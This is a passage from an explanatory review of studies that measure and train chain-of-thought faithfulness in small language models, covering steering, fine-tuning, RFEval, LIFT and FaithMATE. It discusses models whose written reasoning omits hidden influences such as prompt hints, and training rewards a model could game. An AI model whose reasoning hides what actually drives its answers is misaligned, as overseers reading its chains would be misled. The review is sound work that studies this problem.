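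Most low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one solution, the model calculates that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", and recalculates it to more decimal places. Zhao and colleagues report that about 12% of such checking steps in the Qwen model, and 21% in a small Nemotron model, scored below 0.005. The octagon check confirms a result the model already had, so there was little for it to change, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model was only pretending to check.

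Zhao and colleagues then looked for a direction that controls whether a model uses a step. They built a steering vector from the difference between steps that scored at least 0.9 and steps that scored zero. Adding this vector to a step's tokens should make the model use the step more, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

The researchers tested both effects on steps whose numbers they had altered. For the engagement test, they took cases where the model gave the right answer despite the altered step, added the vector to that step, and counted how often the answer became wrong. For the disengagement test, they took cases where the altered step had led to a wrong answer, subtracted the vector, and counted how often the right answer returned. The table gives the results on MATH for three small reasoning models, at whichever layer worked best. They had built the vector from a different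 set of competition problems.

| Model | Engagement, random vector | Engagement, real vector | Disengagement, random vector | Disengagement, real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 2.0% | 49.8% | 30.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 5.0% | 14.0% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Nemotron (1.5B) | 21.5% | 59.5% | 44.6% | 56.3% |

The vector clearly has an effect in the engagement test, especially in the Qwen model. The disengagement results are weaker than the paper suggests when it calls them "far stronger" than those of random vectors. For Llama and Nemotron, a random vector did nearly as well, perhaps because any disturbance makes the altered step harder to read.

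The engagement test also has a flaw, because it counts every wrong answer as engagement. If the researchers change a 4 to a 6, a model that uses the step should give the wrong answer that follows from 6, while a model that steering has confused could give any wrong answer. Random vectors only partly control for this, since the steering vector might disrupt the model more than a random vector of the same length.

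Another experiment is harder to explain by confusion. It used cases where the earlier steps contained errors and the model ignored a correct later check and answered wrongly. Adding the vector to the check produced the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. Confusion would seldom correct wrong answers to maths problems, so the steered model must often have been using the check. The vector also increased the model's attention to the steered step by 193% on average. But increasing attention directly had much less effect in most of the engagement tests, so attention is probably not the whole mechanism.

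This kind of steering can make a written step affect the answer, but unlike steering for acknowledgement, it doesn't address causes that the chain leaves out. It can also do harm, since the model in the engagement test had been right to disregard the altered step. A model that follows everything it writes, including its own mistakes, would score well on corruption tests.

Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They steered preselected steps in chains that were already written. Nobody would know in advance which steps of a new chain need steering, so a practical version would have to steer the model as it writes. The researchers would then need to measure the scores again on the new chains, along with accuracy, because a steered model may write different steps as well as use them differently.

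## How does further training change faithfulness?

Further training has lasting effects, unlike steering, which works only while it is switched on. In some experiments, researchers train a model for another purpose, such as medical knowledge or correct answers, and measure how its faithfulness changes. In others, they train it to be faithful. Most of the models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the main exceptions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date.

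### Fine-tuning on answers alone

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions (MedQA), common-sense reading questions (CosmosQA) or maths word problems (GSM8K). The GSM8K examples included worked steps, but the others contained only questions and answers, so they didn't train the models to write out their reasoning.

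The researchers adapted the early-answering, filler-token and paraphrasing tests so each gives a result for a single question. In the early-answering test, if the model first gave its final answer after step 3 of 4, they counted three quarters of the chain as faithful. In the filler-token test, they replaced only the steps after a certain point with filler tokens, and counted those steps as unfaithful if the answer stayed the same. In the paraphrasing test, they reworded the last steps instead of the first ones.

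To compare models, the paper altered each chain of reasoning after 25, 50 and 75% of its steps and counted how often the answer stayed the same. After fine-tuning on MedQA or CosmosQA, Llama generally kept its answer more often when the later steps were cut or replaced with filler, and less often, on average, when they were reworded. All three results count as a loss of faithfulness. The two GPT models changed very little, so the paper's reported average decrease comes mostly from Llama.

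Some of the fine-tuned Llama models' reasoning chains degenerated into repetition. When asked about a man with a painful eye, a version trained on CosmosQA wrote ten steps that kept repeating his symptoms and calling them serious, then diagnosed herpes zoster keratitis. Cutting those steps would hardly change the answer, because they add nothing to the question. The chain is unfaithful because it didn't produce the answer, but this reflects damage to the model's writing rather than a tidy argument that conceals the real reason. The original model's chain was no more faithful here, since it supported herpes simplex keratitis but ended with the same diagnosis of herpes zoster keratitis.

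### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

Basu and Chakraborty write that standard reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. The figure comes from RFEval, a benchmark in which Han and colleagues insert a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning. They compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, MiMo and Olmo 3, from different stages of training. The table shows the percentage of cases each version passed.

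| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.7% | n/a |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered faithfulness scores by 13.7 and 10.5 points. MiMo's score fell by only 0.6 points when reinforcement learning was applied directly to its base model, so reinforcement learning doesn't always have a large effect. Han and colleagues say faithfulness can fall even when accuracy is maintained, but they don't list accuracies alongside these scores.

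One proposed explanation for the drop is that reinforcement learning mainly rewards a correct answer in the right format, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a whole coherent text. As a check, a public reward for step-by-step reasoning was applied to outputs from four DeepSeek-R1 models. Outputs whose reasoning and answer were inconsistent earned slightly more on average (0.67) than consistent ones (0.63), so that reward would not discourage inconsistency.

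The failures may have another explanation. In 69% of the cases that the final MiMo model failed, the flawed argument changed neither the position its reasoning took nor its answer, compared with 38% for the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Han and colleagues suggest that the reasoning in such cases may shift without the answer following, but by their definition a shift in the reasoning would count as an effect. The model may have ignored the flawed argument, or it may have pointed out the flaw and kept its original answer, which the benchmark also scores as a failure.

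Open corrections probably account for many of these cases. A silent return to the original position would also break the benchmark's consistency rule, and inconsistency after the flawed argument made up only 29% of the final model's failures. The difference between the two versions was also large in maths, where the final model passed 7% of cases and the other version passed 34%. Training on correct answers should make a model better at rejecting a flawed calculation, so better error-catching may explain some of the 10 to 14 points.

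Basu and Chakraborty's comparison of 16 models suggests the opposite, since they attribute the DeepSeek-R1 models' high scores to reinforcement learning. But the R1 models they tested are smaller models trained to imitate the output of the original R1. They also differ in size and design from DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored near zero. Han and colleagues' comparison of one model before and after a stage of training better isolates the effect of that stage, though their score is hard to interpret.

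Training pressure can also lead a model to omit relevant influences from its reasoning. RFEval wouldn't detect this, because it checks how a model responds to an inserted argument, not whether the model discloses what influenced it.

### Training on chains that scored well

The simplest way to train for faithfulness is to fine-tune a model on its own most faithful chains of thought. Ley and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measuring faithfulness by the early-answering score, as in their work on attention heads. In some runs they used one chain per question, and in others they sampled ten and kept the highest-scoring one. They then trained on all of these chains or only on the most faithful ones. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy and then its faithfulness score.

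| Training examples | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% / 0.64 | 47% / 0.40 | 64% / 0.30 |
| Questions and answers only | 60% / 0.65 | 38% / 0.38 | 83% / 0.35 |
| One chain for every question | 57% / 0.62 | 46% / 0.49 | 65% / 0.29 |
| The most faithful of those chains | 58% / 0.62 | 43% / 0.51 | 63% / 0.32 |
| The best of ten chains for every question | 61% / 0.66 | 45% / 0.48 | 61% / 0.36 |

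The largest improvement was on LogiQA, but selecting faithful chains contributed little to it. Training on one chain for every question, faithful or not, raised the score from 0.40 to 0.49. Training on only the most faithful chains raised it to 0.51, with a margin of error of 0.03. Without this comparison, the whole increase would have seemed to come from training for faithfulness.

Training affected Llama differently. On AQuA and LogiQA, some versions trained on reasoning chains scored lower on faithfulness than the version trained only on questions and answers. On TruthfulQA, training raised the faithfulness score, but accuracy fell by about 20%. The higher score is doubtful evidence of more faithful reasoning, because a model may score higher on the early-answering test simply because it can answer fewer questions without written reasoning.

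### Training a model to follow an inserted step

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, define a step as faithful if replacing it with an irrelevant fact makes the original answer less likely. In the triangle problem, they might replace the step that finds the hypotenuse with an unrelated sum. The model then continues from the altered step, and the researchers calculate

step score = log *p*(original answer | original chain) − log *p*(original answer | altered chain)

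If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The score for a chain is the average over its steps.

They also use the altered chains as training data. They keep those that score between 0.5 and 8, because below that range the model has typically ignored or corrected the inserted fact, and above it the text is typically incoherent. Within that range, they give more weight to chains with higher scores. They train the model to reproduce only the text after the inserted fact, so that it doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts.

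This procedure removes most examples in which the model noticed that something was wrong. To protect accuracy, the researchers also append the correct answer to the chains with the highest weights, which are those where the inserted fact did most to lead the model away from its original answer. If the original answer was correct, such a chain may argue for one answer and then give another. Training on it would teach the mismatch between reasoning and answer that the method is meant to reduce.

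Swaroop and colleagues trained three models on reasoning chains from 1,000 questions each and compared them with copies fine-tuned only on final answers. The table shows average scores, first for the comparison model and then for the model trained with LIFT. SVAMP is another set of arithmetic word problems.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 1.04 → 2.01 | 0.07 → 0.72 |
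| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 0.54 → 0.98 | 0.09 → 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 0.47 → 0.91 | 0.03 → 0.58 |

These gains are large, but the models were trained on examples of following the same kind of inserted fact that the test uses. A truncation test is better evidence because it removes steps without inserting anything, and truncation scores also rose for every model and dataset, for example from 3.47 to 4.66 for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The models trained with LIFT seem to depend more on their written steps than the comparison models.

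Part of the difference may come from the comparison models, since Lobo and colleagues found that training on answers alone can make a small model look less faithful. The truncation score would also rise if LIFT made the models worse at answering without a chain of thought, but Swaroop and colleagues measured that ability only in the comparison models. They report no significant loss of accuracy when the models wrote a chain of thought, although Mistral's GSM8K accuracy was 41% with LIFT and 50% without it, a gap larger than the reported margins of error.

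### Influences outside the stated argument

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) define faithfulness by comparing two relationships between reasoning steps. One is logical. For each step, they identify a minimal set of earlier steps that the step follows from, which they call its semantic support. The other is predictive, and is measured by how much the earlier steps affect what the model writes next. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that the semantic support accounts for this effect.

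Suppose a chain for the triangle problem finds the hypotenuse, remarks that the area is 30 cm², and then adds the sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. The perimeter follows from the hypotenuse and has nothing to do with the area. But if the number 30 in the remark about area makes the model more likely to write 30 for the perimeter, part of the influence comes from outside the stated argument. The score is

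unfaithfulness = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

Here *D*₂ measures how much each step and the answer depend on their semantic support, and *D*₁ measures how much they also depend on other earlier steps. If *D*₂ is 1.5 and *D*₁ is 0.5, unfaithfulness is 25%.

Efficiency is the share of all this dependence that belongs to steps leading to the answer. The remark about area doesn't lead to the answer, so the model's use of earlier steps to write it counts as inefficient. Reasoning can be faithful but inefficient if the model openly takes unnecessary steps, and it can be efficient but unfaithful if every step leads to the answer but something outside the stated argument also influences the model.

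Liu and colleagues base their training objectives on the graph of logical relationships rather than on the scores themselves, which take a lot of compute to calculate. They report that the training improved faithfulness, efficiency or both without lowering accuracy. They also found that models were less certain when the answer depended on steps that don't logically support it. But neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

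Their definition measures only dependence between parts of the written reasoning, with the prompt held fixed. If a hidden cue in the prompt, such as a professor's hint, leads a model straight to an answer, that influence appears in neither *D*₁ nor *D*₂. Training could therefore improve this score without making the model more likely to mention the hint.

### Training on one test and measuring six

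FaithMATE, the framework of Sun and colleagues, examines whether training on one faithfulness test improves a model's scores on others. For each question, the model writes several chains, and the researchers score them with one test. Suppose four chains score −0.10, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30 on early answering. The chain with 0.30 becomes the preferred text and the one with −0.10 the rejected text. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred chains, while direct preference optimisation uses both. The trained model then writes new chains, which the researchers score with all six tests:

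transfer from test *i* to test *j* = score on *j* after training on *i* − score on *j* before training

The six measures are continuous versions of the four corruption tests, CC-SHAP (which compares how the words of the prompt contribute to the answer and to the explanation), and parametric faithfulness. Training on CC-SHAP required too much compute, so the researchers used it only for measurement. They left out cue tests because the results depend on how one decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

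The experiments used Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with science questions from OpenBookQA and logic questions from LogiQA. The table shows how often training on one kind of test raised scores on another. "Text-based" refers to the corruption tests and also to CC-SHAP when it is used for measurement.

| Training test | Measured on | Dataset | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based | Parametric | Both | 40 of 48 (83%) |
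| Parametric | Text-based | OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Parametric | Text-based | LogiQA | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| One corruption test | The other three | OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 (63%) |
| One corruption test | The other three | LogiQA | 51 of 72 (71%) |

Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable training target because its gains carry over more consistently. But the difference is small: its gains carried over in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%), against 40 of 48 (83%) in the other direction. The 55 also exclude Llama on LogiQA after supervised fine-tuning, the setting where fine-tuning compared worst with preference optimisation. Counting the five missing comparisons as failures would lower the 85% to 78%. A stronger argument for the parametric target is that training on one corruption test improved the others in only 67% of comparisons overall.

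The gains also varied in size. On OpenBookQA, training on filler tokens raised the parametric score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 83% of the gain from training on that score directly. Training on added mistakes raised it by 0.010. On LogiQA, training on filler tokens produced 79% of the direct gain, and training on early answering produced 23%. Parametric training in turn produced 83% of the direct gain in early answering and 86% of that in filler tokens. Preference optimisation raised scores by an average of 0.020 across the tests, compared with 0.013 for supervised fine-tuning.

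The corruption tests sometimes conflicted. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. A model scores well on the added-mistakes test when its answer changes, and on the paraphrasing test when its answer stays the same. A faithful model should do well on both, because it should respond to changes in meaning and not in wording.

Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every setting, by an average of 7.8 points with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3 with preference optimisation. On LogiQA, it rose in 17 of 30 settings and was almost unchanged on average. Since OpenBookQA accuracy rose whichever test the researchers trained on, much of that gain may come from fine-tuning on any of the model's own chains. Training on randomly chosen chains would show how much of the improvement in accuracy and faithfulness depends on the ranking.

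### Combining two trained models

Because training on one corruption test didn't reliably improve the others, Sun and colleagues tried merging models trained on different tests. They subtracted the original weights from each trained model's weights, summed the differences, scaled the sum, and added it to the original weights. The table shows some results for Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA. Higher scores are better except for paraphrasing, where the ideal is zero.

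| Version | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained on early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Trained on filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| These two merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

The merged model's early-answering score was 0.256 higher than the original model's, more than three times the sum of the two separate gains. The researchers see this as a sign that different kinds of faithfulness reinforce each other. But merging includes a scaling factor, so the extra gain may come from moving the weights further from the original ones. Scaling up the weight change in a single trained model by the same amount would test this.

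Paraphrasing scores moved away from zero in all six merged models, even compared with the model before any training. These models became more sensitive to harmless rewording as well as to missing or false steps. This looks more like a general increase in sensitivity to the text than better use of its meaning.

### More faithful reasoning or better test scores?

The best evidence that further training really changes faithfulness is that training on one test can improve scores on a very different one. In FaithMATE, the parametric test changes the model's weights and then has it answer without a chain of thought, so a model can't do well just by learning how to respond to altered text. But fine-tuning might also make a model's answers easier to disturb by any kind of unlearning. To rule this out, the increase in changed answers would have to be smaller when the model unlearns an irrelevant sentence,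 as in Mitsuhashi and colleagues' control, than when it unlearns the actual reasoning steps.

Agreement among the corruption tests is weaker evidence because all their scores start from the model's confidence after reading its original chain. Training that raises this confidence can therefore raise several scores at once. Scores on early answering and filler tokens, which both remove reasoning, improved most often when the researchers trained on another corruption test.

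Training also visibly changed the reasoning chains. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health, but wrote that spas were mostly about aesthetics or stress reduction and might not improve health. After training, it gave the same answer and cited the supplied fact that rest is good for health. Sun and colleagues found that better agreement between reasoning and answer accounted for most of the gains shared by several text-based tests. Better agreement makes the reasoning more coherent, but not necessarily more faithful.

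Basu and Chakraborty used the test itself as the training reward. In a small trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they deleted a reasoning step during training and rewarded the model if its answer changed. The average reward was −0.13 for their main version and −0.34 for training on correct answers alone, but they didn't measure faithfulness afterwards. Their proxy for necessity, which measures how far deleting a step shifts the probabilities of the answers, was only 0.0000035 during training, so the answers evidently still depended very little on any single step.

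Such a reward also carries the risk that a model could earn it by becoming fragile, because it penalises the model for recovering from a missing step. LIFT's selection of training examples similarly excludes most cases of self-correction.

None of these training experiments shows whether the models became more likely to mention what influenced them. Sun and colleagues excluded cue tests, and the tests in LIFT alter only the written steps. A model could learn to depend on every step it writes while a hint in the prompt still shapes those steps without appearing in them. Researchers could check for this by running cue tests before and after training a model on a corruption test, as long as they didn't also train it to mention cues.
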